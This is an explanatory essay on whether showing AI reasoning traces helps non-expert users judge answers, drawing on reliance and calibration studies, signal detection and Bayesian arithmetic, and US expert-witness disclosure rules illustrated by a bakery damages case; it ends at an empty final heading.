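# When displayed AI reasoning helps or misleads non-expert users

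## What users are shown, and how to tell whether it helps

Many AI chatbots display some reasoning along with their answers. A reader who knows the subject can check that reasoning line by line. But people often ask about things they do not know well, such as a tax rule or a lab result, and then they can only judge whether the answer seems right. Researchers have begun to test how accurate those judgments are. Seeing the reasoning may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may simply lead them to accept more of both.

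The displayed text comes from reasoning models. These are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that write intermediate text before answering, breaking the problem down and trying out approaches. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the idea to a 2022 prompting trick in which the user told an ordinary model to "think step by step". In September 2024 OpenAI built the trick into a model called o1, using reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards outputs that succeed. Anthropic followed in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose users could switch an "extended thinking mode" on or off and read the resulting text. Companies do not always show this text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes reasoning tokens (the small pieces of text that make up the reasoning) as invisible through the company's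 programming interface, and Anthropic tells developers that they receive a summary, never the raw version.

### Four displays

Suppose a tenant asks how many days' notice a landlord has to give, and the system answers "60". The simplest display shows only the answer. A full reasoning trace shows all the intermediate text, perhaps a page of it, including a false start that used the rule for yearly leases and its correction. A trace summary is a shorter rewrite shown in place of the trace, and it may well leave out the false start. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model writes once the answer exists, in this case a paragraph on why 60 days is correct.

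An after-the-fact explanation can look just like a trace summary on screen, but it is produced differently. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared all four displays. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the traces, and GPT-4o-mini condensed the traces into summaries. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the after-the-fact explanations, so participants in that group read justifications for R1's answers from a model that had not produced them.

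A full trace is closer to the source, but it may still lack faithfulness, the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which traces fell short of it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) set faithfulness aside. They separate the trace from the form in which a user sees it, and ask what each form does for the reader. That seems the right place to start here, because a faithful trace may be unreadable to a layperson, and an unfaithful one may still happen to expose a mistake. Only tests on readers can settle whether a display helps them.

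Such tests must account for differences between displays other than length. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) showed one group a full trace first, with the final answer behind a button, and showed another group a summary and the answer together. The summaries came from GPT-5, which does not expose its full traces, so the full traces came from a different model. The researchers chose questions on which both models did equally well, but a gap between the two groups could still come from the order of reading or the way each model writes.

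### Four things to measure

A questionnaire can measure trust, which is how far people say they would depend on a system. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can measure it by counting how often people adopt the system's answers. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, who defined trust as an attitude that people hold under uncertainty and vulnerability.

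Scharowski and colleagues describe the confusion that results when researchers use "trust" both for how often people follow a machine and for how much they say they trust it. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, explanations raised "trust", measured as the percentage of cases where people followed the machine. In an experiment on university admissions, explanations did not change trust, measured as a score on a survey scale. The results look contradictory but may not be about the same thing. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) still uses "trust" in its title for a measure of how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI's.

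Users' reported trust and their behaviour are related to some extent. In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with AI help. Those who reported more trust in the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who reported less relied more on the underlying evidence. But a survey cannot replace measuring behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Logs of real conversations are also incomplete. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they contain what users write next but very little of what users privately believe or later decide.

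Relying more on an AI helps users only when its answers are right. Adopting a wrong answer is overreliance. A helpful display should improve discrimination, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, rather than lead users to accept more or fewer of both. Many studies do not isolate discrimination. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, all selected for measuring appropriate reliance in some objective way, and found that 16 reported the plain accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a person who spotted the AI's mistakes from one who followed a good AI on everything.

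Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they, or the system, are right. It is easily confused with discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who knows that an AI is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers are wrong. Another user, who is 95% confident in the right answers and 85% confident in the wrong ones, discriminates a little but is very overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues measured both, comparing participants' estimates of their own performance with their actual performance and checking whether they were more confident on the questions they got right.

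On some tasks, a person who rejects a wrong AI answer must still find the right one. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question identifies the right answer, but a five-option exam question still has four candidates left. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) treats error recovery, which means rejecting the wrong AI answer and giving the right one instead, as a separate outcome from agreement with correct predictions. Both outcomes varied with the task and the form of support.

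### Putting a number on discrimination

Two rates provide most of the information about whether displayed reasoning helps users. The acceptance rate for right answers is the share of the AI's right answers that users accept, and the acceptance rate for wrong answers is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If a user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the two rates are equal, whether both are 10% or both are 95%.

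One could just subtract one rate from the other. Psychologists generally prefer a measure from signal detection theory, which they developed for observers trying to pick out a faint signal from noise. It has the name d' (say "d-prime"):

d' = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

The function z turns a percentage into a point on the horizontal axis of the standard bell curve, which is centred on zero and has a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) of one. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The scale stretches towards the ends, which fits the intuition that the last few percentage points are hard to gain. For example, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly three times as long as the step from 50% to 55%.

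The theory behind the formula assumes that each answer seems more or less convincing to the reader, who accepts any answer above some threshold. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes d' as the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and the criterion as the position of the threshold. A display can therefore make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, or it can lower the threshold so that readers accept more of both.

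*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this approach to people who supervise AI systems, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who take AI advice. The measure has a practical weakness in small experiments. Palod and colleagues gave each participant only four wrong answers, and a participant who accepts all four has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers then have to pool participants or adjust the extreme rates.

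### The same display with a better AI

In a hypothetical test, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Users who see only the answers accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They therefore accept 42 right answers and reject 20 wrong ones, for a total of 62 correct judgements.

If a persuasive display then raises acceptance to 90% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, users accept 54 right answers and reject only 8 wrong ones, so the total is 62 again. They rely on the AI much more but judge its answers no better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations similarly increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

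Suppose instead that users shown an informative display accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They then accept 54 right answers and reject 28 wrong ones, so they judge 82 correctly. The values of d' are 0.52 for the answer alone, 0.44 for the persuasive display and about 1.8 for the informative one. Almost all of the persuasive display's effect is to make users more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. If d' had stayed at 0.52 while users accepted 90% of right answers, they would have accepted about 78% of wrong ones, close to the 80% in the example.

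The results change when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same but the AI is right 90 times in 100. Users who see the answer alone now accept 63 right answers and reject 5 wrong ones, for 68 correct judgements. Users who see the persuasive display accept 81 and reject 2, for 83. The results change because there are many more right answers to accept, not because users have become better at spotting errors. The table shows the number of correct judgements out of 100, with the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers at the head of each column.

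| AI right, out of 100 | Answer alone (70%, 50%) | Persuasive display (90%, 80%) | Informative display (90%, 30%) | Accepting everything (100%, 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 55 | 80 | 50 |
| 60 | 62 | 62 | 82 | 60 |
| 90 | 68 | 83 | 88 | 90 |

The persuasive display raises users' acceptance of right answers by 20 percentage points and of wrong answers by 30. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the display does more good than harm only when the AI is right more than 60% of the time. But some mistakes are often worse than others. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the display leads users to accept 18 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones per 100, which does net harm if believing a wrong answer (about a drug dose, say) is more than six times as harmful as doubting a right one.

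In the last column, where the AI is right 90 times in 100, accepting every answer beats even the informative display, whose users reject 9 right answers to catch 7 wrong ones. They can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well but reject too many. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate poor discrimination from relying on the AI too much or too little. They record how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, then calculate the best score a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach while siding with the AI equally often. The person's shortfall from that score is discrimination loss, which comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is what the rational decision-maker could gain by siding with the AI more or less often.

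Reliance loss appears in real data. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions and deepfake videos with advice from an AI, which was right 77% of the time. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, which is close to chance. According to the researchers' model, those people would have done much better by taking more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

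Experimenters usually fix the AI's accuracy much lower than that. Palod and colleagues gave every participant four right and four wrong answers, and the AI in the study by Fernandes and colleagues was right on five questions out of ten. Palod and colleagues explain that with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust everything are right most of the time, and every display looks good. Lower accuracy is sensible for studying discrimination, but it makes users' overall accuracy in the experiment a poor guide to a product that is right nine times in ten. In the table, the same display reduces users' correct judgements by five when the AI is 50% accurate, makes no difference at 60% and adds fifteen at 90%. What Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, varies just as much. For the persuasive display, it would be 47% at the lowest AI accuracy in the table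 and 9% at the highest.

The two acceptance rates apply more widely, because anyone can recombine them for an AI of any accuracy. But the table assumes that people accept the same share of wrong answers whether wrong answers are rare or common, which may be false. In the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were scarce. In one condition where targets made up 10% of the items, people missed over half of the targets. If people miss AI errors the way they miss targets in a labelling task, users of a mostly right AI will accept a larger share of its wrong answers than participants did in an experiment where half the answers were wrong.

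### Why look at expert witnesses

Courts have faced a version of this problem for much longer. The factfinder, the judge or jury who decides what happened in a case, regularly has to rule on engineering or medicine without training in either, relying on the word of someone who has it. One of the law's responses is expert disclosure, the duty to reveal an expert's opinion and the basis and reasoning behind it. Researchers have also run many experiments on how jurors take in what experts tell them.

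The comparison's main limit is that a court tests the expert before and during the testimony, while a chatbot's user reads alone. The judge can exclude the expert, and the other side can study the report in advance, hire its own expert and cross-examine. So disclosure may work in court largely because an opponent has the time and motive to look for weak steps in the expert's reasoning.

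## Theory: can a non-expert judge an expert's reasoning?

An opposing expert can point to weak steps in an argument, but the judge or jury still has to decide which expert is right about them. Learned Hand described this difficulty in a 1901 article on expert testimony. Courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to settle a technical question. If the experts disagree, the jurors have to choose between two statements "founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Hand did not expect explanations in court to solve this, because even understanding the experts' terms takes a whole course of reading and experiment. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, calls this problem the expert paradox. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, recounts an early version from Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender.

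Saks (2023) calls it "more of an illusion than a solution" for jurors to believe whichever expert seems more credible, as they would with any other witness. The legal scholar Scott Brewer set out the objection at length in 1998. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) summarises his argument that judges and juries lack the understanding to assess the science, so they fall back on the experts' credentials, reputation and demeanour, and their decisions become arbitrary. A juror who sides with the more confident toxicologist may well be right, but only by luck, and Brewer thinks courts owe people more than that. He calls this standard "intellectual due process", which *No Need to Toss a Coin* describes as the idea that a decision without good grounds for belief is not legally justified.

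Brewer proposes giving the decision to people with both legal authority and scientific training, such as specially trained juries or an agency staffed with scientists. This solves the problem by replacing the non-expert, so it doesn't help a non-expert reading a chatbot's answer.

### What a novice can use

Goldman, a philosopher, is somewhat more hopeful. He considers a novice who faces two experts with opposite views and has no time to become an expert. Scientists can judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's claims with their own opinions, but a novice has no opinions in the field worth comparing. Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

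A reasoning trace offers arguments, but Goldman doubts that novices can get much from arguments directly. An argument justifies a person in believing its conclusion only if they have good reason to accept the premises and to think that the premises support the conclusion. Many of an expert's premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. For example, once a doctor explains that ferritin is a protein that stores iron, a patient can understand the claim that low ferritin causes tiredness but still cannot tell whether it is true or whether it fits their case.

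A novice also does not know which objections an expert would raise. This seems especially serious for displayed reasoning, because a trace contains only the considerations the model wrote down. A reader can follow every line of an argument about a tax deduction without suspecting that it omits an exception.

Goldman's alternative is indirect justification, in which the novice judges the expert from how the expert argues. Suppose one expert answers all the other's evidence, while the other never manages a reply. The novice cannot tell whether the answers are sound, but a plausible explanation is that the first expert knows more. That gives the novice some reason to believe the first expert's conclusion, though Goldman calls it an indicator, not a proof. He is even more wary of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they respond, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be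 smooth without knowing much. He also cites Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay highly for it, as in adversarial legal systems.

Indirect justification depends on having an opponent. A reasoning trace may look like a debate because it contains objections and replies, but the same model generates both, so the reader does not learn whether a critic would have raised other objections.

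Some other evidence, such as who funded a study, is easier to use because it requires no knowledge of the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement from other experts, since established people in a field certify newcomers who have mastered its methods and basic facts. The value of a credential therefore depends on how reliable the field is.

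Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because those answers become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now starts. Jurors rarely have such records for the experts in front of them. Chatbot users have them for some tasks, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, where they can see whether the formula works, but they may wait years to learn whether pension advice was correct.

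### Teaching the factfinder or asking it to defer

In 1993 the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller described two ways out of the paradox. An expert can educate jurors until they can decide the question themselves, or can give an opinion and have the jurors defer to it. Showing a chatbot's reasoning looks like an attempt to educate the user, while showing only the answer relies on the user deferring. Cheng acknowledges that the two approaches overlap. Students accept much of what their teachers say on trust, and sensible people do some checking before they defer to an expert.

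Cheng argues that American law mostly relies on educating jurors to judge expert testimony themselves. Standard instructions in one group of federal courts tell jurors to judge it as they would any other witness's testimony, and Oklahoma's tell them that they need not surrender their own judgement to anyone's training. His main objection to this approach is that jurors have too little time. People spend years learning to assess work in a field, and he doubts that jurors could do it with ten hours of instruction.

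A little education may even do harm, by producing people who no longer defer to experts but still know too little to decide well. Cheng's example is a 1996 case about whether a nicotine patch had caused a heart attack. The expert was Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago. Judge Richard Posner, a former law professor at the same university, wrote the opinion upholding the exclusion of Fozzard's testimony for lack of scientific rigour. Cheng finds it bizarre that a law professor should correct a professor of medicine on a medical question. The example shows how confidently an intelligent outsider may rule on a technical argument, though it does not establish that Posner was wrong about the patch.

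Courts may have reasons to let laypeople decide even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Allen (2015) points out in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems* that evidence law also reflects concerns about how to organise trials and about governance more broadly. Those concerns hardly apply to someone who just wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together.

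Cheng would have jurors decide whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether the drug actually does. If the community believes it, jurors would have to treat it as established. Individual experts would still testify, but their testimony would serve as evidence of what their community thinks. The rule covers only facts, so jurors would still make value judgements, such as whether a manufacturer was careless. Where experts are divided, the rule doesn't apply and jurors would decide as they do now. Cheng accepts this because he thinks a court can do little better than a coin flip in such cases.

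Caudill and colleagues agree that jurors cannot judge the science but doubt that jurors can judge the consensus either. The parties would hire experts who disagreed about what most scientists believe. To choose between those experts, jurors would need to know how the relevant scientific communities work and who speaks for them, which outsiders usually don't know. Caudill and colleagues would give the task to judges, who hear many experts over the years and may get better at it with practice. A judge would hold a hearing before the trial and, if they found a consensus, instruct the jury to follow it. In a separate reply to Cheng, Evans also wants judges to reason about consensus when deciding which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves.

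The lawyer Nathan Schachtman rejects the proposal altogether. He asks whether the relevant community for a claim about a drug and heart attacks would be cardiologists or epidemiologists, and whether a consensus might shield a study with suspect data from scrutiny. Caudill and colleagues reply that the parties must remain free to challenge any claim of consensus, including by arguing that the data behind it are bad. This is reasonable, but it brings some of the original scientific dispute back into court. Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng’s Consensus Rule* adds that four Supreme Court decisions and a revised federal rule endorse having judges screen expert opinions. This argument addresses what the law already requires, but not whether judges screen those opinions well.

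Cheng's question is probably easier than the original one in many everyday cases, though it may be no easier in a hard-fought trial. Caudill and colleagues give the example of smoking, where most people already know what doctors think. Someone who asks an AI about a drug dose can check the answer against the official leaflet without knowing any pharmacology. The AI's own statement that experts agree is much weaker evidence, because the reader is trusting the same system twice.

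### When an argument should change a belief

Probability theory makes Goldman's worry about polished arguments more precise. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the effect that a convincing argument should have on a reader:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing if right) / P(convincing if wrong)

Odds are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before the reader reads the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds after the reader finds it convincing. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how often the reader finds the writer's arguments convincing when the answer is right, divided by how often the reader finds them convincing when it is wrong.

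Suppose an AI is right 80 times in 100, and a reader finds its reasoning convincing for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The reader is then convinced by 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so about 83% of the convincing answers are right. The formula gives the same result, since 4 × 0.95/0.80 is 4.75, and odds of 4.75 to 1 are about 83%. Finding the reasoning convincing should therefore raise the reader's confidence in an answer by only about three percentage points, from 80% to 83%.

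If the reader instead finds the reasoning convincing for only 20% of wrong answers, they are still convinced by 76 right answers but by only 4 wrong ones, so 95% of the convincing answers are right. The table shows both cases, along with what the reader should conclude from an unconvincing argument.

| Share of wrong answers that sound convincing | Answers that convince, out of 100 | Chance right if convincing | Chance right if unconvincing |
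|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 83% | 50% |
| 20% | 80 | 95% | 20% |

A reader may feel equally sure after a convincing argument in either case. The cases differ in how convincing the writer is when wrong, which the reader cannot learn from a single argument. A reader who is 95% confident after every convincing argument is well calibrated in the second case and overconfident by 12 percentage points in the first. If wrong answers were also convincing 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be one, and reading the argument should not change the reader's belief.

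Even a fluent writer's argument is informative when it fails to convince. In the first case, an unconvincing argument should lower the reader's confidence from 80% to 50%, a much larger change than the rise after a convincing one. But only 8 in 100 arguments fail to convince, and these include only 4 of the 20 wrong answers.

To update correctly, readers need at least a rough idea of how convincing the AI is when it is wrong. They can learn this only by finding out that some answers were wrong and remembering how convincing the reasoning looked. That gives them a track record in Goldman's sense, but of the AI's arguments as well as its answers. People who rarely learn which answers were wrong have little chance to build such a record.

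Goldman uses the same ratio to work out when a second expert's agreement should count. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a novice starts with even odds. The expert's endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, equally good expert who reached the same view independently raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman shows that this can also happen when the second expert follows the first only some of the time. For example, someone who echoes the first expert 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

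An after-the-fact explanation can have the same defect. If a model justifies right and wrong answers equally well, its justification is no better than the follower's agreement. A reasoning trace could do better, because the model writes it before settling on an answer and might get visibly stuck or contradict itself more often when it is going wrong, though readers may not notice these signs.

### Why readers may update too much

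Readers may update more than the formula implies they should, and processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, may be one reason. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background, although the colour was unrelated to whether the statement was true. Familiar words and a tidy order could presumably have a similar effect.

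Relying on fluency can be reasonable when judging a human speaker. People who explain something badly often do not understand it well, so a clear explanation may be some evidence of understanding. It is much weaker evidence if the writer can be equally clear about things it has wrong. Language models can write orderly, grammatical prose about a statute that does not exist, so the habits people learned from talking to one another may mislead them when they read a model's reasoning.

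A related problem is the illusion of understanding, in which people think they understand something better than they do. In a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. Readers of an AI's reasoning usually don't have to explain it in this way. They can follow each sentence and feel that they have checked the argument when they have only understood what it claims.

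Cheng describes a similar problem in court. A layperson may understand the gist of a scientific study but lack the context to know how much weight a single study deserves. He sees no reason why an expert's clarity should indicate reliability. He cites research in which non-experts preferred explanations that sounded confident, even ones with false details, while experts were more sceptical.

Difficult text may mislead people too. Caudill and colleagues warn that research papers can be so hard to read that an outsider who gets through them gains a false sense of technical mastery. This suggests that a smooth summary of an AI's trace and a long, technical trace could both make users overconfident, the summary because it is easy to read and the trace because finishing it feels like an achievement. Showing the whole trace may therefore not be enough to fix the problem of a misleading summary.

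### What the theory predicts

Displayed reasoning should help most where a reader can check a step more easily than solve the problem. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,633 takes some time by hand, but if the reasoning gives 89 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in a minute. The same may hold outside mathematics. If the reasoning cites the right section of a housing statute, a tenant who could not have found it can still look it up and read the number of days it specifies. But if the reasoning depends on whether a shadow on a scan looks like a harmless cyst, checking that step takes almost as much training as reading the scan.

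Easy checks help only if they catch the kinds of mistakes the AI makes. The fluent writer's reasoning, for example, convinces the reader of 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Suppose that half of those wrong answers depend on a misquoted rule, that the reader looks up every rule, and that all the right answers pass the check. Only 8 wrong answers then pass, so the reader can be about 90% confident in the answers that remain, instead of 83%. But if the AI always quotes rules correctly and its mistakes come from misapplying them, looking them up leaves the figure at 83%, although the reader may well feel more confident. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments on how the effort of checking affects overreliance.

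Displayed reasoning should mislead readers when they judge it by its fluency instead of checking it. They would then accept more right answers and more wrong ones, their ability to tell the two apart (d') would hardly change, and their confidence would rise faster than their accuracy. Researchers could test this by rewriting a wrong argument in smoother prose without changing its claims. Readers who check the claims should reject it as often as before, while readers who go by ease of reading should accept it more often. Researchers could also plant errors both in steps that a layperson can check and in steps that need training. If readers are checking, they should catch many more of the errors in the steps that a layperson can check. If they catch few of either kind, showing them the reasoning has probably done little more than persuade them.

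Goldman's account of debate also implies that a critique from a separate source should help readers more than extra reasoning from the same model, provided the critic finds more serious faults in wrong answers than in right ones. A critic who can attack any answer equally well would only make readers doubt every answer more.

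## Court rules: what experts must disclose, and to whom

In a lawsuit, the opposing party acts as a separate critic. US federal courts require that it receive an expert's full reasoning months before a jury hears any of it. The judge can also test the reasoning and exclude it from the trial. Jurors usually hear a shorter version from the expert, whom the other side's lawyer then questions.

### What the opponent receives

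Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert whom a party hires to testify must sign a written report containing "a complete statement of all opinions" they will give and "the basis and reasons for them". The report must also include the facts or data the expert considered, any exhibits, the expert's qualifications and recent publications, the cases in which they testified in the past four years, and their pay.

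Unless the court sets another timetable, the report is due at least 90 days before trial. The other side then has 30 days to answer with a rebuttal expert. Its lawyers can also question the first expert under oath before trial, in a deposition. A party normally cannot use in court anything it left out of the report. Since 2022, prosecutors in federal criminal cases have had to give a similar account of their experts' opinions if the defendant asks for one.

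Some of what experts must disclose is the indirect evidence that Goldman thinks a novice can use, such as credentials and signs of a conflict of interest. But the opposing lawyer gets it first and chooses what to show the jury. A juror would probably learn nothing from a list of forty earlier cases, but the lawyer can find out that the expert testified for the same side in all of them.

The opponent does not see how the expert reached the opinion. Since 2010, Rule 26 has protected drafts of the report and most messages between the expert and the lawyers from disclosure. Before that, lawyers and experts avoided putting things in writing, and some parties paid one expert to think the case through and another to testify. An expert's report is therefore closer to an after-the-fact explanation than to a reasoning trace. It leaves out the false starts, and it may be unfaithful, since an expert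 can settle on a figure first and find reasons for it later. The rules allow this and leave it to other people to test the stated reasons.

### What the judge tests

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true: the expert's knowledge will help the factfinder, the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data", it comes from "reliable principles and methods", and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment added the phrase "more likely than not" to the rule.

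Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight, meaning how much the evidence should count once the jury has heard it. The amendment makes clear that the judge must first decide whether the requirements are met. The judge should therefore decide whether an expert has applied a sound method badly, rather than leave that to the jury.

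The judge's role as gatekeeper comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal and test-tube studies and on an unpublished reanalysis of human data. The lower courts rejected this evidence under a 1923 test that admitted only methods scientists generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced that test. Judges should now ask whether the reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it fits the dispute. They may consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and how widely scientists accept it. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to cover testimony from non-scientists, such as engineers and accountants.

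Judges are usually laypeople in the expert's field too. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented from part of the *Daubert* decision, worried that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". Cheng makes much the same complaint about Posner and the nicotine patch. But judges have some advantages over jurors, including written arguments from both sides, time to read them, and the option of a hearing where the experts answer questions.

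*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows that a judge can look for a gap between an expert's data and opinion without knowing much science. An electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he worked on. His experts cited a study in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different kind of tumour from his. The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. It said courts need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit*" (bare say-so) "of the expert", because there may be "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

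An AI's reasoning has the same gap when it quotes a rule correctly and then misapplies it.

### What the jury hears

Jurors do not usually read the expert's report. It is generally hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts, so the expert has to testify in person. Two other rules affect how much of the expert's reasoning jurors hear.

Rule 703 lets experts rely on material that the jury could not otherwise hear, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. For example, a doctor can rely on a colleague's notes. But the party calling the doctor may reveal those notes to the jury only if their value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion "substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect". This limit is meant to keep jurors from treating the notes as evidence in their own right when nobody can question the colleague who wrote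 them. As a result, jurors may hear an opinion without some of its grounds.

In criminal cases, the Constitution also limits what experts may tell the jury. Furman summarises *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an expert violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses by passing on an absent analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for a finding about drugs. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without revealing it, but most have held that the expert may not. The committee put off any change to Rule 703 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

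Rule 705 lets an expert give an opinion and the reasons for it "without first testifying to the underlying facts or data", unless the judge orders otherwise. Lawyers once had to recite the facts in long hypothetical questions before the expert could answer, which was tedious and let them argue their case in advance. The opposing lawyer can still demand the data during cross-examination, but this works only if the lawyer already knows what to ask about, so it depends heavily on the earlier report.

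### A damages report, from disclosure to cross-examination

Suppose a bakery sues the company that installed a faulty oven. An accountant testifying for the bakery estimates its losses over one year. Sales in the previous year were $1.2 million, and the accountant assumes they would have grown 10% to $1.32 million. Actual sales were $900,000, so the bakery lost $420,000 in sales. It saved 60 cents in costs for each dollar of lost sales, which leaves a lost profit of $168,000. The accountant adds $250,000 for damage to the bakery's reputation, "based on my experience".

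The report includes all of this, along with the spreadsheets. The installer's accountant reads it and notices that sales had grown by only 2% a year until then. At the deposition, the installer's lawyer asks where the 10% came from, and the first accountant answers that the bakery's owner supplied it. The installer's accountant also learns that a supermarket with its own bakery opened across the street that spring, and estimates that it took $100,000 of the missing sales.

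The installer then asks the judge to exclude the testimony. Comparing sales before and after a fault is a standard method, so the judge will probably let the accountant present the lost profits and leave the growth rate for cross-examination. A stricter judge might decide that the owner's hopes are not "sufficient facts or data". A judge who applies *Joiner* would probably exclude the $250,000, because the report contains no calculation that connects it to the bakery's records, and the jury would not hear that figure from the accountant.

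At trial, Rule 705 allows the bakery's accountant to state the $168,000 loss before giving the facts behind it. If the cost estimate depends partly on a trade association's survey, Rule 703 may prevent the bakery's lawyer from reading the survey to the jury, although the installer's lawyer can ask about it. In cross-examination, the installer's lawyer asks the accountant where the 10% came from and how fast the bakery had grown before. At 2% growth, expected sales would have been $1.224 million and the lost profit $129,600. The installer's accountant later gives an estimate of the supermarket's effect, and if the jurors accept that as well as the 2%, the loss falls to $89,600.

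Jurors don't need to know accounting to follow either correction once someone has pointed it out. But a layperson who read only the report could check every multiplication and find no mistake. The report gives the growth rate without the sales history that makes it look doubtful, and it doesn't mention the supermarket. A chatbot user who asked for the same estimate would have the same problem, even with a complete reasoning trace. The example assumes that the lawyer asks good questions and the jurors pay attention, and jury research gives reasons to doubt that this always happens.

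### Giving the factfinder the means to test a conclusion

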